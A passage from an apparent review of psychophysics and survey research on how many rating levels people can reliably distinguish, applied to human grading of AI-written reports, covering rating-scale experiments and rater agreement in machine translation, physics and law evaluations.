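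An experiment by Stewart and Chater gives evidence that people judge an item by comparing it with the previous one. Listeners heard sounds at eight loudness levels, each played at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous sound influenced the answer less, but accuracy fell. If listeners had judged each sound on its own and the previous sound had only biased their answers, accuracy should have risen when that influence weakened.

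### Critics of the relative judgment model

Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, found that the model wrongly predicts low accuracy when tone 10 follows tone 1. Nine options remain in that case, so the model's noise is large, but measured accuracy after the largest jumps is high. Adjusting the model to fit this result made it fail elsewhere, and they concluded that the model fits averages at the expense of detail.

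Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, checked three more data sets and found the same high accuracy after the largest jumps in all three. When fitted to individual answers instead of summary graphs, the model predicted this effect, because the largest jumps always end at the edge of the range, where fewer mistakes are possible. The predicted effect was still too small. Stewart then changed the model so that listeners sometimes compare a tone with the one two places back, which improved the fit but left errors in the two data sets that used visual lengths. Adding comparisons with tones further back would improve the fit again, but Stewart acknowledges that a model allowing comparison with any earlier tone would in effect rely on long-term memory, which the original model was meant to do without.

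*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) more directly challenged the idea that people identify a line by judging how it differs from the previous one. When people were asked to report that difference, they did poorly, and their pattern of mistakes differed from the pattern in identification. Guest and colleagues think people more likely compare each line with remembered examples.

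Laming accepts that this result may count against the model of Stewart and colleagues, but rejects the conclusion that judgment is absolute. Laming argues that people register only whether a stimulus is greater than, less than or about the same as the last one, and that the number they attach to a large difference is very uncertain. Four listeners each identified ten tones 3,000 times without feedback. When a tone came twice in a row, the two answers correlated at between 0.52 and 0.74, but the correlation was much lower after large jumps between tones. This supports the idea that people make some use of the previous item as a reference point, though there were only four listeners and they differed a great deal.

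For grading, the data matter more than the dispute over how to explain them. If people rely on remembered examples, studying sample reports at each level should help graders. If people compare each item with the last one, graders need a reference report in front of them as they work. An organisation can do both without knowing which explanation is right.

### Practice and other exceptions

Some people exceed Miller's range. Musicians with absolute pitch can name 50 or 60 pitches, an exception that Miller mentioned and said he could not explain. Friedman (1967), in *Absolute judgment of more than 32 categories (5 bits)*, tested line lengths and divided lines, and reported median limits equivalent to 28 and 45 categories in two studies.

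For decades, most researchers believed that practice made little difference. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, report that Weber, Green and Luce gave people 12,000 trials with six tones and paid them for accuracy, but performance improved by only 8.5%. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky practised on tones in a soundproof booth for days and barely improved.

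Rouder, Morey and colleagues (2004), in *Learning in a unidimensional absolute identification task*, got a very different result with lines. Three people practised identifying 30 lengths, and their average accuracy rose from 42% to 70%. Two of the three had co-written the paper, so Dodds and colleagues repeated the experiment with twelve newcomers, who gained about 0.8 bits over ten sessions, equivalent to roughly 75% more categories. A further experiment used pairs of dots in a dark room so that people couldn't measure them against the edge of the screen, and six participants still gained 0.55 bits.

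In the larger series of experiments that Dodds and colleagues summarised in 2010, the best participants reached the equivalent of 17.5 stimuli after about ten hours of practice. Of the 58 participants, 22 exceeded nine categories, the top of Miller's "seven plus or minus two". In *Increasing Capacity* (2011), Dodds, Donkin and colleagues found that practice helped with line length, line angle and pitch but not with loudness. People who started out better gained more, and practice greatly reduced one of the biases that carry over from one trial to the next.

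So the limit isn't fixed, at least for some attributes. But these participants learned the correct answer after every mistake, thousands of times. Someone who grades AI reports for ten hours without feedback will at best become more consistent, and may only repeat the same errors.

People can also exceed the limit when stimuli vary in several ways at once. Pollack and Ficks varied six properties of a sound, including its frequency, intensity, duration and location, with five possible values each. Listeners rated each property separately, and their six ratings together conveyed 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 categories. That is only 1.2 bits per property, or between two and three levels, although people can distinguish four or more levels of many properties when they judge them alone. Similarly, a grader who scores accuracy, coverage, clarity and sourcing may convey more in total than one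 who gives a single grade, but judge each quality less finely than if it were the only one.

People can recognise thousands of complex objects, such as words and faces. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli*, in *Psychological Science*, describes experiments in which line lengths became harder to tell apart as the set grew, while letters became easier. Recognising a particular report would presumably be just as easy, but placing it on a quality scale means reducing everything in it to one number.

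### Judging beauty and prices

Pombo and Pelli (2023), in *Beauty isn't special*, measured how much information a numerical rating of a complex object carries. Fifty people rated the beauty of photographs of people, scenes, animals and things on a scale of 1 to 10. They rated sets of 3, 4, 6 and 10 images, and saw each image five times per set. Because beauty has no correct answer, Pombo and Pelli calculated how well a single rating matched that person's own average for the image.

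The information rose with the number of images and levelled off at 2.3 bits, or about five categories. A repeat with new people and images gave 2.1 bits. The limit was no higher than for simple tones, even though photographs are richer.

The figure is probably too high to be a good guide to grading. It measures how closely people agreed with their own ratings from a few minutes earlier, not with other people's. The images covered almost the whole range of beauty, which made them easier to tell apart. Even the largest set yielded only 50 ratings per person, and estimates of information from so few ratings tend to be too high.

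Order effects also occur with complex objects. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, asked 25 people to guess the prices of 100 Ikea chairs from photographs. For 23 of the 25, guesses moved towards the previous guess. In a second experiment, 28 people judged women's shoes priced from £6 to £140. For a given pair of shoes, a previous guess that was £10 higher was associated with a current guess about £1.60 higher. In both experiments, people also overestimated low prices and underestimated high ones.

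These order effects are real but modest. Everything about the previous item explained under 4% of the variation in people's guesses, while the true price of the item they were guessing explained 42% to 49%. When another 28 people saw the true price after each guess, their typical error fell from about £30 to £22, and the pull of the previous guess largely disappeared. A smaller pull towards the previous item's true price replaced it.

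Laming argues that the same dependence on the previous judgment affects exam marking and medical screening, so a marker's standard can drift over a long session. If it also affects graders of AI work, a mediocre report will score slightly higher than it otherwise would when it follows an excellent one that received a 5. Always reading one company's reports right after another's could then bias the comparison between them. Giving each grader a different random order would turn this bias into noise, which averaging can reduce.

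### Seven categories and seven-point scales

Designers of rating forms sometimes cite Miller to justify using about seven points. Miller himself remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point scales on intuition, and that Pollack's results suggested the intuition was fairly sound, at least for pitch. Miller's seven also refers to the number of items people can hold in short-term memory, but he considered the similarity between the two limits a coincidence.

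Even among simple attributes, the number of categories people can tell apart ranges from about 3 to more than 20, so the results don't single out seven. Hake and Garner also found that offering people far more options than they could tell apart did no harm.

At 2.6 bits, a scale with more than six or seven levels can still be useful. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, 2.6 bits corresponds to a reliability of 0.97. By the ordering formula, a rater with that reliability could correctly order reports from neighbouring levels of a 13-level scale 90% of the time.

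Few graders of complex work are likely to be that reliable, because they misread passages, weigh merits differently and disagree about what a good report is. People naming tones don't have these problems. A grader with a reliability of 0.8 conveys 1.16 bits, less than half of Miller's average. For such a grader, disagreement about quality limits the scale well before any general limit on human judgment does, and seven levels may be too many.

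Written descriptions of the levels might help graders tell more of them apart. Miller's experiments gave people numbers to remember without describing what each one meant. According to Laming, people exceed about five levels only when a physical reference lets them split the range in two and judge each part separately. A description such as "covers every district that flooded" could serve as a similar reference, because a grader can check it against the report without remembering other reports. "Shows good judgment" could not serve this purpose, because graders would have to supply their own standard.

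A grader who only needs to decide which of two reports is better can read them side by side, without remembering a scale. Having to remember a scale causes most of the error when people judge tones and lines. Side-by-side reading would not settle a disagreement about whether accuracy matters more than clarity.

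## Experiments that varied the number of options given to people

The simulations did not settle whether people answer less accurately when given more options. Researchers have tested this by asking people the same questions with different numbers of options. Opinions, unlike numbered tones, have no answer key, so these experiments mostly measure consistency. They compare a person's answers with each other, with the same person's answers some weeks later, or with other things the person reports.

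### One restaurant on eleven forms

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them undergraduates, to think of a shop or restaurant they had visited recently. Each person gave it an overall mark from 0 to 100 and rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness, on each of eleven forms. Ten forms had between 2 and 11 numbered options, with labels only at the ends ("very poor" and "very good"). On the eleventh, people wrote down any number from 0 to 100. Each person got the forms in a different random order, and 129 people completed everything again one to three weeks later.

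Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the two occasions. Internal consistency, measured here by Cronbach's alpha, is how strongly the answers to the five questions correlate with one another on one occasion. Preston and Colman assessed validity by correlating each person's total over the five questions with that person's overall mark. They assessed discriminating power by comparing the totals of the people who gave the highest and lowest overall marks, using a t statistic (the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error). People also rated the forms from 0 to 100.

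| Options | Test-retest | Internal consistency | Validity | Discriminating power (t) | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 19.2 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 16.8 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 18.6 | 82 | 86 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 21.5 | 81 | 85 | 63 |
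| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 22.2 | 82 | 83 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 23.7 | 81 | 82 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 22.3 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 23.0 | 77 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 23.4 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

Forms with two, three or four options did worst on nearly every measure of quality, and quality improved little beyond about seven options. However, none of the differences in internal consistency or validity was statistically significant, and the only significant differences in discriminating power were between the three-option form and the forms with 9 and 101 options. The clearest differences were in the correlation between single answers and the combined score from all the forms, which rose from 0.87 with two options to 0.95 with five and 0.97 with seven. On this measure, the forms with two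 to four options did significantly worse than all the forms with more options.

The fall in test-retest reliability at 101 options is weak evidence that very long forms make people less consistent. The difference between 0.94 and 0.90 only just passes the usual 5% threshold, and with 55 pairs of forms, we would expect two or three differences to pass by chance. People also wrote their answer on the 101-option form instead of circling it, so the number of options was not the only thing that changed.

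Preston and Colman found no significant difference between five options and seven in any of their tests of reliability or validity. The two differed only in people's preferences, because people felt that seven options let them express themselves better. Preston and Colman still recommended seven, nine or ten options, and thought the popularity of five-option forms less justified.

The design may also have made the forms look more alike than they are, because someone who has just circled 8 out of 10 for promptness can remember that answer and convert it to the next form. The validity benchmark was a mark from 0 to 100 given by the same person, so it may have favoured the longest form.

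### Earlier recommendations, from two options to twenty-four

In 1924 Symonds recommended seven options, but in 1939 Champney and Marshall argued for many more. Sun and colleagues report that Champney and Marshall favoured 18 to 24 because reliability kept improving up to about 22. *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) describes the same results as a marked rise up to 12 options, smaller gains up to 30 and a slight decline after that. In both accounts, reliability kept rising well past seven options.

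Other researchers found that the number of options hardly mattered. According to Preston and Colman, Bendig's experiments in the 1950s found that test-retest reliability was roughly constant from 2 to 9 options and dropped at 11. Matell and Jacoby (1971) tested forms with 2 to 19 options and concluded that neither reliability nor validity depended on the number. They thought researchers could merge the answers from forms with many options into two or three categories without losing anything.

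A finding of no difference in these experiments is hard to interpret because the expected differences are small. In the earlier model with a fixed error, moving from five options to ten raises reliability from 0.77 to 0.79. A researcher would need about 6,000 people on each form to have an 80% chance of detecting that as a difference between two test-retest correlations. Most of the experiments were far smaller, so they could have missed a gain or loss of this size from the extra options.

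In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) simulated answers to 30 questions, rather than collecting them from people, on forms with two to nine options. Reliability and validity improved as options were added, but hardly at all beyond seven, and they concluded that the best number was between four and seven. *Response Options*, an online guide to questionnaire design, excludes simulations from its list of evidence because they cannot capture people's difficulty in telling many options apart. The range of four to seven therefore shows where the benefit of less rounding becomes small, but it doesn't show that an eighth option does any harm.

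### Sliders and fixed options

Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to rating scales with different numbers of options. According to *Strongly agree* (2019), the University at Buffalo's news release about the experiment, everyone answered a 44-item personality questionnaire twice. One group used two options and then three, the next used four and then five, and so on up to ten and eleven, while a sixth group used a slider both times.

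Measurement was less precise with two to five options than with six, and forms with more than six, including the slider, had no advantage. Simms told the university that six "appears to be the magic number" and that a slider gives only an appearance of precision. Sun and colleagues describe the slider as inferior to six options on several measures of validity, but Simms and colleagues themselves conclude only that it was no better. They also found that correlations with outside measures did not follow the same pattern as precision, so the evidence for six options is mainly about consistency.

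The experiment on momentary moods that Sun and colleagues cite in favour of sliders had a different result. In *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment*, Haslbeck, Martínez and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned students to use either a slider or a seven-point scale on their phones. The students rated 14 feelings, such as sadness and stress, up to six times a day for two weeks. After exclusions, the slider group had 56 people and the seven-point group had 63. Everyone had also completed standard questionnaires about psychological symptoms before the two weeks began.

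A person's average moods correlated more strongly with those symptoms in the slider group than in the fixed-option group. The average correlation was 77% larger for general symptoms, 44% for anxiety, 140% for depression and 147% for stress. Both groups took about the same time to answer, 137 seconds with the slider and 135 with fixed options.

The slider's extra levels do not seem to have produced this gain. When Haslbeck and colleagues rounded the slider answers to seven equally spaced levels, the rounding explained an estimated 70% of the difference in how strongly the moods correlated with each other, but none of the difference in correlations with symptoms. They suspect that the slider captured small changes near zero that the seven-point form recorded as zero. But rounding would have erased many of those changes too, so the rounding result counts against this explanation.

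Chance could account for some of the gain. With about 60 people in a group, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.13. The 14 moods and four symptom scores all came from the same people, so an unusual group would affect all the comparisons at once. The size of the effect surprised Haslbeck and colleagues, who asked for a replication. *Slider vs. Likert Scales*, a preprint on a three-week experiment of the same kind with 406 people and 21,730 reports, found no significant difference in reliability or validity. It had more than three times as many people, so it is better evidence that the two formats perform about equally well. *Investigating measurement equivalence of visual analogue scales* (Kuhlmann, Dantlgraber and Reips, 2017) likewise found that sliders and fixed options behaved similarly in most respects for personality questions.

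The need for a steady finger doesn't seem to limit a slider's precision much. In *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, researchers asked 3,761 people to set a 0 to 100 slider to exactly 31, and 87% landed between 30 and 32. People can therefore enter a number they have in mind, but this task didn't test whether they have a precise number in mind when they rate their sadness.

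### A reliability gain too large for rounding to explain

Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of formats, ten in all, from five options to a slider. The 3,434 Taiwanese pupils in the study answered 60 questions about six kinds of career interest. Each class used two or three neighbouring formats that overlapped with another class's, which let the researchers link the results. The table shows their reliability estimates, averaged over the six interests.

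| Format | Average reliability |
|---|---|
| 5 options | 0.72 |
| 7 options | 0.80 |
| 9 options | 0.83 |
| 10 to 20 options | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| 101 options | 0.87 |
| Slider | 0.88 |

Yang and colleagues estimated that the gains slowed sharply at 7.6 options. Yet the two formats with the most options had the highest reliability for all six interests, which conflicts with the idea that reliability falls once people have too many options.

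The improvement is much larger than less rounding could produce. When Yang and colleagues simulated an 11-question test with 200 people, reliability rose from 0.840 with five options to 0.856 with continuous answers. The pupils' reliability on 10 questions rose by about 0.16, ten times as much. Some of that may reflect differences between the classes, since different pupils used the slider and the five options. The rest must have come from the finer formats changing how pupils answered. The experiment did not measure validity, so it cannot show whether that change was for the better.

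### Why the results differ

Lewis (2017), in *User Experience Rating Scales with 7, 11, or 101 Points*, attributes the inconsistent findings mostly to differences in setting and in what researchers tried to optimise. The choice of reliability coefficient is one such difference. Preston and Colman found that scales with 101 options had internal consistency as high as those with eight, but lower test-retest reliability. Maitland (2009), in *How Many Scale Points Should I Include for Attitudinal Questions?*, describes Alwin's analysis of more than 300 survey questions that people answered repeatedly over time. Two-option questions were the most reliable, followed by those with four, five and nine options, while six and seven did worse. This nearly reverses Preston and Colman's ranking. One possible reason is that a two-option question records only which side people are on, and they may change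 sides less often than they change how strongly they feel.

Yang and colleagues blame the statistical methods for some of the disagreement. They argue that researchers have underestimated the reliability of sliders by grouping the answers into categories before analysing them, and cite a simulation in which this lowered reliability from 0.80 to 0.50. But the simulation used only two categories. One of the slider studies they criticise used 51, which according to the rounding formula would have barely lowered reliability.

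Adding up answers to several questions also hides the effect of the number of options. Five questions with two options each produce six possible totals, and five questions with five options each produce 21, so the totals from Preston and Colman's two-option form could distinguish more than two levels. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, going from three options to continuous answers raised reliability from 0.810 to 0.856 with 11 questions, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 with 61. A grader who gives a flood report one overall score has no other questions to compensate for having few options, so results from long questionnaires probably understate the value of extra options for grading.

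Labels also complicate the comparison, because a longer form needs more of them if every point is labelled. Simms and colleagues did this, and beyond seven options people had to distinguish "strongly agree" from "very strongly agree". Preston and Colman labelled only the ends, so their respondents did not have to make that distinction. If the longer forms in the first experiment gained nothing, the wording may be part of the reason. *Response Options* cites two studies in favour of labelling every point, but nobody can write 101 clearly different labels. Comparing five labelled options with an unlabelled slider changes both the number of options and the labelling.

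Researchers disagree about whether to include a middle option. Simms believes that some people choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they are unsure or can't be bothered, and therefore prefers an even number of options. *Response Options* cites studies in which removing the middle option lowered validity. According to Maitland, Alwin found that three-option questions were less reliable than those with two or four, but that five-option questions had no clear disadvantage compared with those with four or six. A middle option may therefore matter more on a scale with few options. A grader's 3 out of 5 is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that the report is average or that the grader is unsure.

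Maitland warns that people who find a long form too demanding may take the first acceptable option or round their answers. Preston and Colman's respondents found the 101-point form the slowest and hardest to use. But sliders may not have this drawback. Ulitzsch, Vollbracht and colleagues (2026), in *Likert Versus Visual Analogue Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, reanalysed two experiments with repeated daily reports and estimated that inattentive answers were up to 3 percentage points more common with fixed options than with sliders. The gap was present throughout one experiment and grew over the days in the other. Kutscher and Eid gave people forms with 4, 6 or 11 options and also let them choose their own. The self-chosen forms performed better, so the best length may vary from person to person.

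### How reliability can rise without validity

Offering more options can make people's answers more consistent across questions by capturing how generous or strict each person is. Suppose some people rate everything higher than others do. On a two-option scale, a generous person who would give 90 and a strict one who would give 70 both choose "good". On a 0 to 100 scale, the difference between them appears in every answer, so answers to different questions correlate more strongly.

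A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let each answer be the sum of the person's opinion, a habit that affects all of that person's answers equally, and random noise. Give the opinions a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 1.5, and average five questions, which reduces the noise variance to 0.3. In this invented case the coarse form hides the habit completely, while on the fine form it has a variance of 0.5. Internal consistency is then

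(opinion variance + habit variance) / (opinion variance + habit variance + 0.3)

which is 1 / 1.3 on the coarse form and 1.5 / 1.8 on the fine one. The test-retest correlation has the same value if opinions and habits stay the same between the two occasions.

| Measure | Coarse form | Fine form |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Test-retest correlation | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Correlation with the person's overall mark | 0.72 | 0.79 |
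| Correlation with the person's true opinion | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The third row assumes that the overall mark contains the same habit as the answers, plus noise with a variance of 0.5. Every quantity that a researcher can observe improves, even though the answers follow people's opinions less closely. Preston and Colman's validity measure could have this problem, because the same person gave both the ratings and the overall mark. It is less of a concern for Haslbeck and colleagues, whose symptom questionnaires used four or five fixed options, so any habit tied to the format should have favoured the seven-point form over the slider.

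Maitland reports that Saris and Gallhofer also think habits of this kind are more common on long forms. They still consider up to 11 options useful, and recommend labeling the ends with extremes such as "completely agree" so that everyone uses the same reference points.

Simms and colleagues found that more options improved precision but not correlations with outside measures. Shared habits would produce this pattern, but so would a small, genuine improvement. If reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.85 without any habits, a correlation of 0.40 with an outside measure should rise only to about 0.41, and an experiment with 1,358 people could not detect that change.

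A finer form can also be more reliable but less valid if it captures differences that people can report consistently but that don't matter to them. Viswanathan and Sudman (1992) draw this distinction in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses*. A shopper who thinks of breakfast cereals only as high or low in calories could still rate them consistently on five points, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the difference between a 4 and a 5 affects what the shopper buys. Viswanathan and Sudman had people sort products into as many groups as they liked on various attributes. When people later rated the products, they used fewer of the available options for attributes that had produced fewer groups. Similarly, a council that only wants to know whether a flood report is ready to use may not need ten levels of quality, even if graders can apply all ten consistently.

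### One opinion from each person

Most of these experiments can't show whether two graders would agree, because only one person rated each thing. Students rated their own sadness, which nobody else can report, and Preston and Colman's respondents each rated a shop or restaurant they had chosen themselves. One person's total may be higher than another's because the restaurant was better or because the person was more generous, and the reliability coefficients count both as real differences.

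On a capability scale, a grader's generosity is a source of error that test-retest reliability doesn't measure. Graders A and B always scored the flood reports one level apart, but each would have perfect test-retest reliability if they gave the same scores again a month later. So a form with a test-retest reliability of 0.94 could still give a report a different level depending on who graded it.

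Preston and Colman report that Bendig's raters agreed with each other about equally with three, five, seven and nine options, and less with eleven. To separate the effect of the form from that of the rater, an experiment needs several people to score the same items on both a short form and a long one.

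## How well human graders agree on fine and coarse scales

For about twenty years, machine translation researchers have had several people score the same text, on scales of many lengths. Much of their data comes from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Research teams run their systems on the same test texts, and people judge the translations.

### Five-point ratings and rankings of translations

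When WMT began in 2006, raters scored translated sentences from 1 to 5 for fluency (how natural the sentence sounds) and adequacy (how much of the original meaning survives). Graham, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* that the kappa between raters in 2007 was 0.31 for adequacy. In a separate evaluation, published in 2009, that used a single seven-point scale, kappa was 0.25.

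Unweighted kappa falls as levels are added, which may be partly why these values look poor. In the earlier model, it drops from 0.33 with five levels to 0.25 with seven, so the extra levels alone could explain the lower figure.

The 2007 raters also scored some translations twice, and the kappa between their first and second scores was 0.54. The scale was the same, so the number of levels can't explain why raters agreed with themselves so much better than with each other. Much of the disagreement between raters must have come from lasting differences in their standards or priorities.

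WMT then asked raters to rank several translations of the same sentence from best to worst, and used this method until 2016. Raters didn't agree much better on rankings than on ratings, even though people compare tones and lines far better than they name them. In the 2007 trial, kappa was 0.37 for ranking whole sentences, and from 2011 to 2014 it was 0.40, 0.33, 0.26 and 0.37. Raters who see two translations together must still decide whether a clumsy sentence is worse than a slightly inaccurate one. Graham and colleagues also object that a ranking discards how much better one translation is than another.

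### Scoring from 0 to 100

Graham and colleagues proposed a method now called direct assessment, in which raters score translations on a 100-point scale. Raters see one translation at a time because an excellent translation could lower the scores of others on the same screen. The researchers also added deliberately damaged copies of some translations, to filter out raters who did not consistently score them lower than the originals.

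They tested the method by repeating WMT's 2012 evaluation of Spanish–English translation in both directions, with online crowd workers, for about $40 per system. The resulting ranking was in line with the original one. With a similar number of judgments, the new method found more statistically significant differences between systems. WMT adopted direct assessment in 2017.

To correct for severity, the WMT organisers standardise each rater's scores:

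standardised score = (score − rater's average) / standard deviation of the rater's scores

Suppose one rater's scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's average 75 with a standard deviation of 20. When standardised, a score of 70 from the first rater becomes 1.0, while a score of 80 from the second becomes only 0.25. The organisers then average the standardised scores for each system. In the 2020 English–German figures in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), this correction moved one system from fifth place out of ten to eighth.

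Standardising works only if the raters see similar mixtures of good and bad work. If one rater gets the better systems, subtracting that rater's average removes a real difference. Standardised scores also depend on which systems are in the batch, which matters little for ranking but makes them unsuitable for saying that a system has reached level 4.

It is less clear whether the extra points themselves improved agreement. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) compared five-point ratings of fluency with ratings from 1 to 100. According to Freitag and colleagues, the paper concluded that the longer scale removed raters' individual preferences and made them more consistent with each other. But a harsh rater can be harsh on any scale. Standardising each rater's scores removes a constant difference in severity, and it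 works on five-point ratings too.

### The same seven levels with different raters

Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators score the same English–German translations on the same scale, which ran from 0 to 6 with written descriptions at every second level. Each text had ten translations, three by people and seven by machines.

On the same seven-level scale, the crowd's average scores for the ten translations ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. The professionals also ranked all three human translations above every machine translation, while the crowd ranked one human translation below two machine translations. Adding more levels would not have given the crowd workers the knowledge they lacked.

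### Marking errors instead of choosing a score

Freitag and colleagues argue that any score for a translation rests implicitly on the errors a rater notices, so raters should record those errors. They used a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Professional translators highlighted each error in a segment (usually a sentence), chose its category, and called it major, minor or neutral. A formula then turned the marks into a score:

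- a major error costs 5 points
- a minor error costs 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation
- a neutral remark costs nothing
- a segment too garbled to analyse costs 25 points

Raters marked at most five errors per segment, so these few coarse choices can produce 55 different totals between 0 and 25. Averaging the totals from three raters gives even more possible scores. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and separating the systems. The distances between totals therefore depend partly on that choice.

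Error marking and the professionals' 0 to 6 ratings ranked the systems in mostly the same order. Freitag and colleagues argue that close systems need the finer method. Their example is two Chinese–English systems that were only 0.04 points apart on the 0 to 6 scale. The two were 0.29 points apart in error scores, but those scores covered a wider range. The gap was 9% of the distance between the best and worst of the ten translations on the 0 to 6 scale and 12% with error marking, so the example shows little gain in resolution.

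Raters also differed in severity when they marked errors. For Chinese–English, the six raters' average error scores ranged from 3.50 to 6.27, although they had similar workloads drawn equally from all ten systems. The eight machine systems' averages ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. Because a system's score could depend more on the rater than on the system, Freitag and colleagues had each rater mark all ten versions of a document.

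Published agreement figures for error marking differ widely. For the 2020 English–German data, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) gives a pairwise agreement of 0.584, while *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) gives a kappa of 0.208 for whole segments. One possible reason is that Freitag and colleagues, according to *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), grouped scores into bins before measuring agreement, which makes the result depend on bin size. Agreement also depends on how detailed the judgments are. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2018) describes raters who agreed that a sentence contained a certain problem but disagreed about which words it covered.

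### Marking errors, then scoring from 0 to 100

Kocmi and colleagues combined the two methods by having raters mark major and minor errors, without categorizing them, and then score the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks in view. They tested this on 13 English–German translations of the same texts, most of them by machines. Two groups of raters used the new method. A third used ordinary error marking, and the researchers compared its marks with WMT's earlier marks on the same segments.

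| Method | Correlation between two groups of raters | Median time per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, then a score from 0 to 100 | 0.48 | 34 seconds |
| Errors with categories, score by formula | 0.28 | 49 seconds |

This comparison favours the new method, because the two error-marking groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order. Even so, 0.48 is low for single scores. Averages over about 156 segments per system were much more dependable, and both methods ordered 95% of system pairs the same way as WMT's earlier marking.

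The raters' own scores also matched the WMT marking better than did totals calculated from the errors they marked, so the fine judgment at the end added some information that the coarse marks had missed.

### More points or outputs side by side

In *RankME*, Novikova and colleagues (2018) tested a longer scale and side-by-side display in separate steps. They took 100 short texts from each of three text-generating systems and had three crowd workers rate each text. The first method was a six-point form. In the second, magnitude estimation, workers compared each text with a reference sentence that had a fixed number, and doubled the number if the text was twice as good. The third added a side-by-side ranking of the three systems' texts. The table shows the intraclass correlation when workers rated each quality in a separate task.

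| Quality | Six points | Magnitude, one text at a time | Magnitude, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For overall quality, moving to magnitudes added 0.19 and the side-by-side display added another 0.08. For naturalness, each step added 0.15. The first step doesn't isolate the effect of more points, however, because it also introduced the reference sentence, which may have helped by giving everyone the same starting point.

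Informativeness barely changed. Workers could check whether a text contained all the required facts, and they already agreed well with six points.

Rating each quality in a separate task made a larger difference than either step. On the six-point scale, the coefficient for overall quality was 0.02 when workers rated all three qualities at once and 0.41 when they rated it separately. For informativeness, it was higher in the combined task, at 0.93, than in the separate one, at 0.78. The side-by-side display did not help consistently, since in the combined task it lowered agreement on overall quality from 0.22 to 0.10.

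### Expert markers in physics and law

Two studies measured how well graders with expert knowledge agreed on long, complex answers. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, collected marks for three kinds of physics work at or near university level. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had reviewers grade solutions to German legal cases. Law students and graduates wrote some of the solutions alone and others with AI help, and language models wrote the rest.

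| Work | Scale | Markers per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short physics questions | Mostly 1 or 2 marks | 3 | All three identical on 77% |
| Physics plots | 0 to 5 | 3 | Correlation about 0.8 |
| Physics essays | 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | 5 | ICC 0.035 |
| Legal solutions | 0 to 100, from ten criteria | 3 | ICC 0.63 |

On the short questions, two of the three markers gave the same mark to another 20.5% of answers. Any two markers therefore matched on about 84% of answers. With so few marks available, many of those matches would have happened by chance.

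The essay markers agreed hardly better than chance, even though they had a guidance scheme. Their marks for the same work differed by 6.8 on average, while two marks drawn at random from the full set, which had a standard deviation of 6.1, would differ by about 6.9. Averaging the marks of all five markers would raise the reliability only to about 0.15, and reaching 0.8 would take about 110 independent markers.

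The essays were very alike in quality, so the 100-point scale and the subjectivity of essay marking may not fully explain why markers disagreed on their order. Markers' totals for the plots differed by 3.5% to 7.4% of the maximum, about as much as their essay marks did. But the plot totals varied far more between students, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so the disagreements left the plots in a clear order and the essays in almost none. The comparison isn't exact, because each plot total added up 14 separate judgments, which lets some errors cancel out.

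The legal reviewers, who also used a 100-point scale, agreed far better than the essay markers. Their highest and lowest scores for a solution still differed by 24 points on average, which corresponds to a typical error of about 14 points in a single score. A single reviewer's scores had a reliability of 0.63, which by the ordering formula supports about three levels if neighbouring levels should be in the right order 90% of the time. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.84, enough for five levels.

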